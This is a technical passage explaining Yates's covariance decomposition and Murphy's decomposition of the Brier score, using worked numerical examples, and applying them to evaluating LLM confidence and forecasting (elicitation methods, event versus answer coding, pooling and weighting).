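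For the ten forecasts, the right-hand column has two points at 0.9, one at 0.6 and one at 0.2. The left-hand column has one at 0.9, two at 0.6 and three at 0.2. The line connecting the two column means rises from 0.45 on the left to 0.65 on the right. The columns are one unit apart, so its slope is 0.20. Foulley derives this slope as the coefficient from a regression of forecasts on outcomes.

A perfect forecaster's line would be the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Yates also draws a vertical line at the base rate and a horizontal line at the mean forecast. These two lines always cross on the line that connects the column means. In the example they cross at (0.4, 0.53), and the bias is this point's vertical distance above the diagonal, 0.13. Scatter appears as the vertical spread of the points around their column's mean.

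A covariance graph shows the forecasts made before events that happened and before those that didn't, whereas a reliability diagram shows whether events with a 90% forecast happened 90% of the time. Here, one event occurred after a forecast of 20%, and another failed to occur after a forecast of 90%. Yates and Curley (1985), in *Conditional distribution analyses of probabilistic forecasts*, applied this kind of comparison to an oddsmaker's baseball predictions, rain forecasts and physicians' diagnoses of pneumonia. They argue that it can reveal tendencies that are harder to see with other methods.

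### Thirty-eight people and twenty basketball games

Yates first demonstrated the decomposition on forecasts of college basketball games. Thirty-eight students and faculty members from two Michigan universities received a list of 20 games to be played within two weeks. For each game they picked a winner, gave a probability between 50% and 100% that their pick would win, and rated their knowledge of the teams as good, fair or poor. Yates converted the answers into forecasts that the home team would win, so 70% confidence in the visitors became a forecast of 0.3.

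Home teams won 13 of the 20 games, a base rate of 0.65. Someone who forecast 65% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.2275. The 38 participants averaged 0.2527, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have received for always saying 50%, and only nine of them beat the constant 65% forecast.

The components show several reasons for this. The mean bias was −0.138, so on average people greatly underestimated home teams' chances. The mean slope was only 0.074. Seven people had negative slopes, though none differed significantly from zero, and two others gave the same forecast for every game. The forecasts still varied far more than the slopes required, with an average variance of 0.0379 against a minimum of 0.0037.

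Yates looked more closely at three people: the best forecaster, the one ranked just above the median, and the worst.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Bias | Slope | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.1762 | −0.160 | 0.280 | 0.0328 |
| Just above the median | 0.2434 | −0.150 | 0.026 | 0.0052 |
| Worst | 0.3686 | −0.118 | −0.075 | 0.0918 |

The best of the three forecasters had the largest bias and the worst had the smallest, so bias does not explain their ranking. The best forecaster came first because of a much larger slope, which outweighed a scatter that Yates considered poor compared with the rest of the group.

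The near-median forecaster had almost no slope but also almost no scatter. This person's forecasts averaged 0.50 and few were far from it, so the score was close to that of someone who always says 50%. The worst forecaster made bold forecasts that were, on average, slightly higher when the event did not happen than when it did. Compared with always forecasting the base rate, scatter added 0.092 to this person's Brier score, the negative slope added 0.036 and bias added 0.014.

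Yates also found that the less people thought they knew about a game, the closer their forecast tended to be to 0.5. Yates calls this "collapsing". Across participants, the average correlation between how little people said they knew and the forecast's squared distance from 0.5 was −0.648. Collapsing could also help explain the bias, because forecasts pulled towards 0.5 will be too low on average when home teams win 65% of games. But underestimating home advantage would have the same effect, and the components don't show how much each contributes.

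Collapsing would be reasonable if people knew when they were ignorant, but these participants' ratings gave no sign that they did. The average correlation between someone's knowledge rating for a game and their score on that game was −0.007, and people who rated their knowledge highly overall did no better than others. A forecast of 50% is therefore hard to interpret, because the forecaster may have weighed strong evidence on both sides or may know nothing about the game. Asking the forecaster which it is may not help much. Yates points out that the participants were amateurs and that professionals might judge their own knowledge better.

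### Why the terms cannot be minimised one by one

Lowering the scatter or the forecast variance reduces the Brier score if nothing else changes, but something else usually does. The variance is zero only when every forecast is the same, which also makes the slope zero. Yates therefore advises minimising the variance for a given covariance.

Suppose the forecaster moves each of the ten forecasts halfway towards their mean of 0.53, so that 0.9 becomes 0.715, 0.6 becomes 0.565 and 0.2 becomes 0.365. This divides the scatter by four but also halves the slope, which is the trade-off. The bias stays at 0.13.

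| Distance moved towards the mean | Slope | Scatter | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.0765 | 0.2470 |
| A quarter | 0.15 | 0.0430 | 0.2333 |
| Half | 0.10 | 0.0191 | 0.2304 |
| Three quarters | 0.05 | 0.0048 | 0.2383 |
| All the way | 0 | 0 | 0.2569 |

At first, the forecaster gains more from lower scatter than they lose from lower slope. Beyond about halfway, they lose more than they gain. The constant forecast at the end has no scatter, but its score is the worst in the table.

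Scatter alone is thus a poor basis for ranking forecasters. Merkle and Hartman similarly warn that scatter is hard to compare between forecasters because it depends on the covariance. Stata's manual suggests that scatter above 0.01 or 0.02 may mean that a forecaster is attempting too much. By that rule, scatter would be a concern for the best of Yates's 38 forecasters but not for the near-median one.

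As an example, *The Covariance Decomposition of the Probability Score* (1995) compares estimates of patients' prospects made by physicians, patients and people who make decisions on the patients' behalf. The physicians were the most accurate overall, even though they were too pessimistic. The patients' estimates had low scatter because they chose the most optimistic category for the large majority of them, but this consistency would not help anyone plan treatment.

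### Hebling Vieira's rearrangement

Hebling Vieira proposed a different arrangement in March 2026 to make the role of variance clearer. It uses standard deviations, which are the square roots of variances. Writing σF for the standard deviation of the forecasts and σY for that of the outcomes,

Brier score = (σF − σY)² + 2[σFσY − Cov(F, Y)] + bias²

Multiplying out the first two terms gives Var(F) + V − 2Cov(F, Y), so the total is unchanged. The first term is the variance mismatch, the second is the covariance deficit, and the third is the squared bias. None of them can be negative, because the first and third are squares and a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The score is therefore zero only if all three terms are zero, which happens only when every forecast equals its outcome.

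For the ten forecasts, σF is 0.293 and σY is 0.490. The variance mismatch is 0.0386, the covariance deficit is 0.1915 and the squared bias is 0.0169. These three terms again add up to 0.247.

Zero forecast variance isn't the ideal, since a constant forecaster has a variance mismatch equal to V. But the terms aren't separate faults that can be corrected one at a time, because a change that worsens one term can still improve the overall score. The example forecasts vary less than the outcomes, so more extreme forecasts could reduce the mismatch. Yet moving the forecasts halfway towards their mean improves the score from 0.2470 to 0.2304, even though the variance mismatch triples to 0.1178.

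A good forecaster can have variance mismatch because outcomes are always 0 or 1, whereas good forecasts of uncertain events usually lie in between. Suppose half of a set of events have a 70% chance of occurring and the other half have a 30% chance, and the forecaster reports exactly these probabilities. Nobody could do better without further information. The expected score is 0.21, of which 0.09 is variance mismatch. Forecasting 1 and 0 instead would eliminate the mismatch but raise the expected score to 0.30.

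*Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) proves that the identity holds for any two sets of numbers. The economist Henri Theil used the same three-way split to evaluate economic forecasts. According to The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil’s Inequality Coefficients*, Clive Granger and Paul Newbold objected in 1973 that the best possible forecast of a series should not be expected to vary as much as the series itself. They preferred a split based on regression.

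Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, had already set out such a split. They fit a straight line that predicts outcomes from forecasts. Its coefficient, β, is Cov(F, Y) divided by Var(F), and it serves as a recalibration factor. If β is below 1, the forecasts are too spread out, and if it is above 1, they are too compressed. With r for the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, the split is

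Brier score = bias² + (1 − β)² × Var(F) + (1 − r²) × V

The middle term is the error from forecasts having the wrong spread, and the last term is the error that remains after the best straight-line correction. The forecaster who correctly reports 70% and 30% has a β of 1 and no expected bias, so the entire score of 0.21 comes from the last term.

In the ten-question example, β is 0.048 / 0.0861 = 0.56. Bias and wrong spread each add about 0.0169 to the Brier score, and a straight-line correction cannot remove the remaining 0.2132. Mincer and Zarnowitz also call β a slope, but it differs from Yates's slope of 0.20, which is the average forecast for events minus the average forecast for non-events. Multiplying each forecast's distance from the mean by β gives the best score, which is why the scores in the shrinking table are lowest near the halfway point.

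## How do the two decompositions differ on the same forecasts?

The ten forecasts and their outcomes fit into one small table of counts.

| Forecast | Event occurred | Event did not occur | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Mean forecast | 0.65 | 0.45 | |

Murphy's decomposition uses the rows, which show how often the event followed each forecast. Yates's uses the two columns of counts, which show the forecasts that came before each outcome.

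Foulley traces this pair of views to a framework that Murphy and Robert Winkler published in 1987. It includes a mirror image of Murphy's formula, in which forecasts and outcomes change places:

Brier score = Var(F) − slope² × V + [Ȳ(F̄₁ − 1)² + (1 − Ȳ)F̄₀²]

For the ten forecasts, this is 0.0861 − 0.0096 + 0.1705 = 0.247. The first two terms together are Yates's scatter, and the bracket is V(1 − slope)² + bias² in Yates's shorter formula.

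### The identity that links them

Both decompositions start from V and arrive at the same score, so whatever they add to V must be equal. This gives the identity that Yates uses to connect them:

reliability = Var(F) + bias² − 2Cov(F, Y) + resolution

In the example, 0.0861 + 0.0169 − 0.096 + 0.0317 = 0.0387, which is the reliability found earlier.

The identity is the covariance decomposition with each outcome replaced by the observed frequency in its group. Reliability is the mean squared difference between the forecasts and these frequencies. The frequencies average to the base rate, and their variance is Murphy's resolution. They have the same covariance with the forecasts as the outcomes do, because all questions in a group share one forecast.

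With resolution moved to the left-hand side, the right-hand side doesn't depend on how the forecasts are grouped. A different choice of bins can therefore change reliability and resolution only by the same amount, provided the terms add up exactly. In Foulley's football forecasts for home wins, the three ways of binning that gave different reliabilities also gave different resolutions, of 0.0639, 0.0644 and 0.0725. Reliability minus resolution is −0.0609 every time, and Yates's terms for the same matches also come to −0.0609.

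The identity also shows that calibration can improve in several ways. Yates discusses a 1980 training experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, who gave people feedback on Murphy's components. The participants' reliability improved and their resolution stayed about the same. Yates points out that they may simply have moved all their answers up or down to reduce the bias, which Yates considers uninteresting. A lower forecast variance or a higher covariance would be much more impressive. Of the two decompositions, only Yates's can distinguish these possibilities.

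### A better forecaster with a lower slope

Now relabel the ten forecasts with their observed frequencies (2/3, 1/3 and 1/4), as in the earlier recalibration.

| | Original forecasts | Relabelled forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.2470 | 0.2083 |
| Reliability | 0.0387 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0317 | 0.0317 |
| Bias | 0.13 | 0 |
| Slope | 0.20 | 0.132 |
| Scatter | 0.0765 | 0.0275 |

In Murphy's decomposition, all of the improvement comes from calibration. Yates's decomposition is harder to interpret because the slope has fallen by a third even though the forecasts are better.

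The slope fell because the original forecasts were too extreme. They ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, while the observed frequencies ranged only from 0.25 to 0.67. This exaggeration pushed the mean forecasts for events and non-events further apart, but it also increased the scatter and, in this example, the bias. Relabelling raises V(1 − slope)² by 0.0272 but lowers scatter by 0.0490 and squared bias by 0.0169, so the Brier score falls by 0.0387.

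The slope is not a proper score, even though it is a component of one, so a forecaster who wanted only a high slope would exaggerate much more. The best strategy would be to forecast 1 whenever the event is more likely than the base rate and 0 otherwise. In the three-group example, this means forecasting 1 instead of 0.9 and 0 for the other two groups, which raises the slope to 0.33 but worsens the Brier score to 0.30.

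Medical statisticians have encountered this problem with the integrated discrimination improvement, the difference between two models' slopes. *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers* warns that this measure can make poorly calibrated models look better. *Net reclassification improvement and integrated discrimination improvement require calibrated models* (2014) makes calibration a condition for using it.

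The reverse can also happen, with resolution rising while the slope stays still. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe two forecasters who each say either 25% or 75%, and who are both perfectly calibrated. All four combinations of their forecasts are equally common. When both say 25% the event never happens, when both say 75% it always happens, and when they disagree it happens half the time. Averaging the two forecasts has the following effect:

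| | Either forecaster alone | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1875 | 0.1563 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0313 |
| Resolution | 0.0625 | 0.1250 |
| Slope | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Scatter | 0.0469 | 0.0156 |

The average forecast separates the questions far better than either forecaster does, and resolution doubles. But its probabilities are too close to 50%, since its 25% should be 0% and its 75% should be 100%. The slope of an average is always the average of the slopes, so it doesn't reflect the extra information. In Yates's decomposition, the whole gain appears as a reduction in scatter.

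### Scatter when calibration is perfect

The relabelled forecasts are perfectly calibrated, at least on these ten questions, and they still have a scatter of 0.0275. This is unavoidable. When every forecast equals its group's observed frequency, reliability and bias are zero and resolution is simply the variance of the forecasts. The linking identity becomes

0 = Var(F) + 0 − 2Cov(F, Y) + Var(F)

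so Cov(F, Y) = Var(F). The covariance is also slope × V, which means that Var(F) = slope × V. Scatter is the forecast variance minus the minimum variance, slope² × V. Therefore

scatter = slope × V − slope² × V = slope × (1 − slope) × V

For the relabelled forecasts, 0.132 × 0.868 × 0.24 = 0.0275.

The proof also shows that the slope is safe to use when forecasters are perfectly calibrated. Resolution is then slope × V and the Brier score is V × (1 − slope), so a higher slope on the same questions always means a better score. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* equates the difference between two models' slopes with the difference between their Brier scores divided by V. This is correct if both models are calibrated, but it fails for the original and relabelled forecasts, where the slope gets worse by 0.068 while the Brier score divided by V gets better by 0.161.

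This result is a problem for Yates's reading of scatter as a response to things unrelated to the event. The relabelled forecasts contain nothing irrelevant, because each of the three values equals the frequency of the event among the forecasts with that value. They still have scatter because the event follows only some of the 2/3 forecasts, so that value appears in both outcome groups.

Among calibrated forecasters, more scatter can accompany more skill. On questions with V = 0.24, raising the slope from 0.132 to 0.3 would nearly double the scatter, from 0.0275 to 0.0504, while improving the Brier score from 0.2083 to 0.168. Scatter starts to fall only once the slope passes 0.5, which is very high for difficult questions. Stata's manual gives a rule of thumb that scatter above 0.01 or 0.02 is a warning sign. On these questions, even the 0.02 threshold would flag every perfectly calibrated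 forecaster with a slope between about 0.09 and 0.91.

It is fairer to compare scatter with the amount that a calibrated forecaster with the same slope would have. The original ten forecasts have a slope of 0.20, for which the calibrated amount is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.0384. Their actual scatter is 0.0765, so about half of it is excess. Foulley describes the scatter in the football forecasts as "noise", but the scatter for home wins was 0.0413, less than the 0.0451 that a calibrated forecaster with the same slope would have had. These figures show no sign that irrelevant information affected the model's forecasts.

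Even the excess can come from overstatement rather than noise. It equals Var(F) − Cov(F, Y), which is positive whenever the recalibration factor is below 1. If a coin toss moved each relabelled forecast up or down by 0.1, then over many such questions the slope would stay the same and scatter would rise by 0.01, as Yates's reading implies. In the original ten forecasts, however, the excess comes entirely from the labels. The three groups are the same before and after relabelling, so the forecaster used the same information both times but overstated it in the original forecasts.

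Yates's interpretation therefore works best when the slope is close to zero, as it was for the finance students who forecast stock prices and earnings. A calibrated forecaster with almost no slope has almost no scatter, so nearly all of the students' scatter was excess.

### Is calibration overrated?

Yates thought that psychologists paid far too much attention to calibration. They wrote reviews about it and designed training programmes to improve it, often without mentioning discrimination. In weather forecasting, Frederick Sanders had found that calibration error usually contributed much less to the Brier score than the outcome variance left within the groups did. Forecasts four days ahead were worse than forecasts one day ahead mainly because they discriminated less well.

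Yates compares two market analysts who always put the chance that a stock will rise at either 20% or 70%. When Analyst A says 20%, the stock rises 20% of the time, and when A says 70%, it rises 70% of the time. When Analyst B says 20%, the stock always rises, and when B says 70%, it never does. Yates argues that the appeal of calibration is largely "aesthetic", and that a smart investor should prefer B and could make a fortune by buying when B says 20% and selling when B says 70%.

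Yates gives no scores for the analysts, but they are easy to work out if prices rise half the time:

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.190 | 0.565 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.565 |
| Resolution | 0.060 | 0.250 |
| Slope | 0.24 | −0.50 |
| Scatter | 0.0456 | 0 |

B's Brier score is more than twice as bad as that of a forecaster who always says 50%. Murphy's resolution is the only term in the table that shows how valuable B is to the investor. B's zero scatter is a clue, but a constant forecaster also has zero scatter. The argument for B therefore depends on Murphy's kind of discrimination. B's slope is strongly negative, so the covariance, which Yates called the heart of forecasting skill, counts against B.

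The example also depends on the investor having B's track record. Someone who hears a single forecast of 70% from B and acts on it will lose money. Yates concedes that proper labels let people read a forecast as a frequency, which is why many users want a forecast at all. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado list screening, triage, pricing and resource allocation as settings where people base decisions directly on predicted probabilities.

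Bad labels can lead a user of the ten forecasts to make worse decisions. Suppose the user can bet on any of the ten events, winning 1 if it happens and losing 1 if it doesn't, and bets whenever the forecast is above 50%. With the original forecasts, the user bets on all the questions given 0.9 or 0.6, wins three bets, loses three and breaks even. With the relabelled forecasts, the user bets only on the three questions given 2/3 and comes out ahead by 1. Both sets of forecasts contain the same information about the questions, although a real user would have to learn the relabelling from earlier questions.

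When a decision depends on a threshold, tiny changes in confidence scores can change the decision. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied scores that determine whether a system accepts an LLM's answer or sends it for review in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* If a review carries a loss of 0.1 and accepting a wrong answer carries a loss of 1, the system should accept answers with a confidence of at least 0.9. For a Qwen model on mathematics problems, refitting the confidence correction lowered the highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of accepted answers fell from 73% to zero. Dey and colleagues conclude more generally that a lower Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions.

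Yates is right that discrimination is harder to acquire. Anyone with enough past data can correct B's labels, but no relabelling will turn A into B. In the ten forecasts, changing only the numbers cut the slope from 0.20 to 0.132 and the scatter by almost two thirds, but left resolution the same. This contradicts Yates's further claim that the variance and covariance of the forecasts, like their resolution, concern more than how a forecaster assigns numbers, so feedback alone is unlikely to change them much.

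### What neither decomposition can see

Murphy's and Yates's decompositions use only the forecast and the outcome for each question, so they can't measure information that was available but got lost before the forecaster settled on a number. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, call the resulting error "grouping loss", which arises when a forecaster gives the same forecast to cases with different true probabilities.

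Let C be the observed frequency for a given forecast, and let Q be the true probability given everything known about the case. Then, over a large number of cases,

Brier score = mean of (F − C)² + mean of (C − Q)² + mean of Q(1 − Q)

The first term is reliability and the second is grouping loss. The third is irreducible because it remains even if the forecaster uses all the available information perfectly.

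Kull and Flach work through an example with eight cases. A model forecasts 0.9 for the first four and 0.3 for the other four. The event occurs in three of the first four cases and two of the last four. A second feature, which the model does not use, shows that the event was certain in two of the first four cases and had a probability of 0.5 in the other six. The Brier score as defined here is half of theirs. It comes to 0.25, made up of 0.03125 for reliability, 0.03125 for grouping loss and 0.1875 for irreducible loss.

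Suppose instead that each of the first four cases really had a 75% chance. The forecasts and outcomes could be the same as before, and then every term in Murphy's and Yates's decompositions would be the same too. But there would be no grouping loss, because the model would have missed no differences between those cases, and the 0.03125 would belong to the irreducible part. Telling the two situations apart requires data about the cases beyond their forecasts and outcomes.

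Recalibration doesn't help with grouping loss either. In a simulation with known true probabilities, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado found that recalibrating brought reliability close to zero but left grouping loss almost unchanged. Giving the model a second variable reduced grouping loss substantially, while restricting its forecasts to a few values increased it.

Grouping loss is a particular concern for LLMs because people ask them about so many different subjects. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) points out that a perfectly calibrated model could be underconfident about US state capitals and overconfident about citations in functional analysis, as long as the errors cancel at each confidence level. Dey and colleagues give a starker example, in which a model is 80% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but all of its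 mistakes come from confusing minutes with hours, so anyone who looks at the questions can predict them.

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, were the first to study this in LLMs. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how consistent its answers were when they repeated the question. The overall calibration curve was close to the diagonal, but when they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

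Chen and colleagues tested four combinations of model and confidence method on three kinds of question. In all twelve results, the estimated grouping loss was smaller than the calibration error. But the grouping loss estimates are only lower bounds, because the analysis can detect differences only between groups that it separates.

Dey and colleagues measured how much a forecast could improve with information that the confidence score leaves out. They trained predictors on the internal states and answer probabilities of four small open models from 2024, then compared each predictor with the best version of it that used only the model's original confidence scores and kept the order of those scores. On 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions, the extra information improved the Brier score by 0.0121 to 0.0169 for all four models. On 1,172 science questions, the improvement was clear for only one model,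 at 0.0101.

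## Which choices in an evaluation change the components?

Murphy's and Yates's formulas take the forecasts and outcomes as given. Someone evaluating an LLM first has to decide which number counts as the model's forecast and what counts as the event. These decisions can change the bias, slope and scatter substantially, sometimes without changing the Brier score.

### Three ways to get a probability from an LLM

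The simplest way to get a forecast from a model is to ask it for a number. The second method uses token probabilities. An LLM writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives "yes" 0.56 and "no" 0.14, rescaling the two to add up to 1 makes the forecast 0.8. The third method is to ask for a yes or no many times and use the share of "yes" answers as the forecast.

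These methods can give different results even if the model's underlying probabilities stay the same. Suppose the forecaster in the ten-question example answers "yes" whenever its probability is above 50% and "no" otherwise. Asking each question ten times gives the same answer every time, so the share of "yes" answers is 1 for the six questions at 0.9 or 0.6 and 0 for the other four. Using these shares as forecasts raises the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.4, the slope from 0.20 to 0.25 and the scatter from 0.0765 to 0.225.

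*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares stated probabilities with repeated answers on events from the prediction market Kalshi. The Brier scores of five models from 2025 were as follows.

| Model | Stated probability | Share of "yes" in ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.165 | 0.239 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.166 | 0.231 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.173 | 0.241 |
| Grok 4 | 0.186 | 0.238 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.196 | 0.267 |

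The paper points out that ten answers can only produce multiples of 0.1, but this can't be the main reason for the difference. If a model answered "yes" with exactly its stated probability p each time, estimating p from ten answers would add p(1 − p)/10 to the expected squared error, which is at most 0.025. The scores rose by 0.052 to 0.074. Rewording the request for a stated probability changed the scores by at most 0.01.

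On factual questions, the ranking of the methods is less clear. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 open models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten answers, verbal hedges such as "probably", and then stated percentages. But in a smaller test without answer options, verbal hedges did better than token probabilities. Terranova and colleagues suggest that token probabilities reflect how fluent the text is when there are no answer options. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) finds that the difference between methods also depends on language. On one multiple-choice test in African languages, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities.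 In English, the gap was about the same for both methods.

None of these studies reports Yates's components, but some of their results can be converted directly. If the event is that the model's answer is correct, the bias is mean confidence minus accuracy. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured confidence and accuracy for five small open models on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question. Mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above mean token confidence on the same questions. On easier tests, stated and token confidence had similar calibration errors, or neither had consistently larger errors.

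Token probabilities also depend on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer and its correctness fixed and changed only the text before it. They tested five open models on four sets of questions, which gave 20 combinations. After the bare question, mean token confidence was 0.149, and it was below accuracy in 18 combinations. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, it was 0.732, and it was above accuracy in all 20. The sign of the bias therefore changed in 18 combinations. In eight combinations, changing the text also clearly reversed whether stated or token confidence was better calibrated.

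Smaller decisions also matter. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that the choice of method for rescaling token probabilities changed the calibration error by 0.149 on average. With one wording of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence number in only 0.2% of its responses on one test. Evaluators usually have to leave out unreadable responses, so they calculate the components only on the questions that remain.

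An evaluation can combine stated probabilities with token probabilities. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) averages all the numbers a model might have stated, weighting each by its token probability. If the model would write 70% with probability 0.6 and 60% with probability 0.4, the forecast is 66%. Their system had a Brier score of 0.186, compared with 0.236 for plain GPT-4o. But it also searched the news and recalibrated its forecasts, and the test had only 72 events, so the result doesn't show how much the weighting helped.

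Most of this evidence comes from small open models, and the commercial models are from 2024 and 2025, so the gaps may be larger or smaller for current systems. Comparing components from different methods still requires checking that the methods agree.

### Event coding and answer coding

The example uses event coding, in which each forecast is the probability that an event will happen. Most studies of LLM confidence instead use answer coding, in which F is the model's confidence in its own answer and Y is 1 if the answer is correct.

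In the example, a forecast of 0.9 or 0.6 becomes the answer "yes" with that confidence, and a forecast of 0.2 becomes "no" with a confidence of 0.8. The "yes" answers were right on two of the three questions at 0.9 and one of the three at 0.6, and the "no" answers were right on three of the four. The components change as follows.

| | Event coding | Answer coding |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.247 | 0.247 |
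| Base rate | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Mean forecast | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Bias | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Slope | 0.20 | 0.075 |
| Scatter | 0.0765 | 0.0128 |
| Reliability | 0.0387 | 0.0387 |
| Resolution | 0.0317 | 0.0317 |

Both codings give the same Brier score, because replacing F with 1 − F and Y with 1 − Y only reverses the sign of the error, and squaring removes the sign. Bias is the average error before squaring, so the sign matters. In event coding, the forecasts of 0.2 were 5 points too low, which partly offsets the excess at 0.9 and 0.6. In answer coding, the same forecasts are 80% confidence in answers that were right 75% of the time, so they add to the excess.

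Murphy's terms stay the same here because the groups keep the same members and V happens to stay at 0.24. They would generally change if the forecaster had also given forecasts of 0.8, because answer coding would merge those questions with the ones forecast at 0.2.

Bias in event coding measures a tilt towards "yes", while bias in answer coding measures overconfidence. Two forecasters show the difference. The first gives 90% for half of the questions, where events happen 70% of the time, and 10% for the other half, where they happen 30% of the time. The second gives 90% where events happen 80% of the time and 30% where they happen 20% of the time.

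| | Bias, event coding | Bias, answer coding | Slope, event coding | Slope, answer coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates both ways | 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Leans towards "yes" | 0.10 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |

Each forecaster looks unbiased in one of the codings. The slope of zero in answer coding means that the forecasters are no more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. They can still know something about the events. The first forecaster, for example, is always 90% confident and is right 70% of the time.

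In event coding, V, the variance of the outcomes, depends only on the questions. In answer coding it equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy), so it also reflects what a model knows and can differ between models that answer the same questions. A model that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident has a Brier score and a V of 0.09. One that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident has 0.24 for both. Yates recommends subtracting V when comparing forecasters, but doing so here would make the two models look equally skilled.

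Answer coding also narrows the range of possible values. On yes-or-no questions, confidence in the likelier answer is always between 0.5 and 1, so the slope can't exceed 0.5 and the scatter can't exceed 0.0625. A slope of 0.2 is therefore more impressive in answer coding than in event coding.

There is some evidence that LLMs lean towards "yes". *LLM-as-a-Prophet* also asked its five models for the probability of "no", subtracted it from 1 and averaged the result with the original forecast. This improved calibration for four of them. Event coding is the natural way to look for a lean towards "yes", but only if "yes" has a consistent meaning across the questions.

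### Yates's warning about factual questions

Yates was sceptical about applying the decompositions at all to factual questions such as "Which is longer, the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal?" A person picks an answer and states their confidence in it, so the event being forecast is "my answer is correct". Perfect resolution would then require people to separate all their right answers from their wrong ones. They could probably do this only if they knew the right answers, in which case they would have given them.

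This argument is strongest when there are two options, because if one is wrong, the other is right. With an open question, such as a stranger's date of birth, a model can correctly assign low confidence to a guess without being able to improve it. Good discrimination in answer coding is then possible and useful, for example for deciding when the model should decline to answer.

Yates also notes that anyone can look up the answer to a factual question, but not the outcome of a future event. Confidence in a fact depends only on what one knows, while a forecast also depends on how predictable the event is. Good components on a trivia test are therefore weak evidence that a model will forecast well. Most of the studies that compare stated confidence with token probabilities use factual questions.

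### Slope without skill

Pooling questions from different topics can create a slope that doesn't exist within any of them. Suppose half the questions come from a topic where events happen 80% of the time, and half from one where they happen 20% of the time. A forecaster says 80% for every question in the first topic and 20% for every question in the second. Within each topic the forecast never varies, so the slope is zero. But over the whole set, the mean forecast is 0.68 for events and 0.32 for non-events, which gives a slope of 0.36.

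On the pooled questions, the forecaster also appears to beat the base rate, with a Brier score of 0.16 against a V of 0.25. Within each topic, V is 0.16, so the forecaster only matches the base rate. Murphy's resolution has the same problem, since it is 0.09 on the pooled questions but zero within each topic.

The covariance shows where the slope comes from. It splits into a part within topics and a part between them:

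slope × V = average of (slope × V) within topics + covariance of the topics' mean forecasts and base rates

In the example, the first part is zero. The second is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and dividing by 0.25 gives 0.36.

Knowing the base rates is a skill, which Yates calls baseline knowledge. On a single topic, it appears as a small bias. When topics are pooled, it appears in the slope instead, which is meant to measure whether the forecaster can tell individual cases apart. An LLM could therefore get a respectable slope just by recognising the type of question. This is a concern for benchmarks with mixed questions, such as ForecastBench.

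Pooling can also hide skill. Suppose a second forecaster gives forecasts of 0.4 before events and 0.2 before non-events in the topic with the 80% base rate, and 0.8 and 0.6 in the other topic. The slope is 0.20 within each topic but −0.04 when the topics are pooled, because the forecaster gives lower probabilities in the topic where events are more common. Reporting the slope for each topic alongside the pooled figure would reveal both problems.

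### Weights and arbitrary labels

Merkle and Hartman worked with an especially mixed set of questions from a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Teams updated their forecasts every day until a question closed. A plain average over all forecasts would give more weight to questions that stayed open longer, so the tournament weighted each question equally. If there are J questions and question j is open for nⱼ days, each daily forecast on question j has weight 1/(J × nⱼ).

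They proved that both decompositions still hold with such weights. Every mean, variance and covariance becomes a weighted one, and the terms add up to the weighted Brier score. But the weights change the components. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* gives each event equal weight, even if it contains several yes-or-no questions. Suppose the three questions at 0.9 in the example belonged to one event and the other seven questions were separate events. Each of the three would then count a third as much as each of the others. The Brier score would fall from 0.247 to 0.240, the bias from 0.13 to 0.10 and the slope from 0.20 to 0.13.

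It is harder to decide which outcome to count as the event. "Will the president stay in office?" and "Will the president leave office?" are the same question with opposite outcomes. Defining the event as a change from the status quo doesn't work for every question, so Merkle and Hartman choose the event at random for each question, calculate the components, repeat the process and average the results. The Brier score is the same whichever outcome is chosen.

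With yes-or-no questions, this shuffling pushes the base rate towards 0.5 and the bias towards zero. For a large set with the same mix of forecasts and outcomes as the ten in the example, the slope would be 0.18, the scatter 0.079 and the bias zero. The bias would no longer reflect the tilt towards "yes" or the overconfidence. Shuffling makes sense when the labels are arbitrary, but otherwise it discards information.

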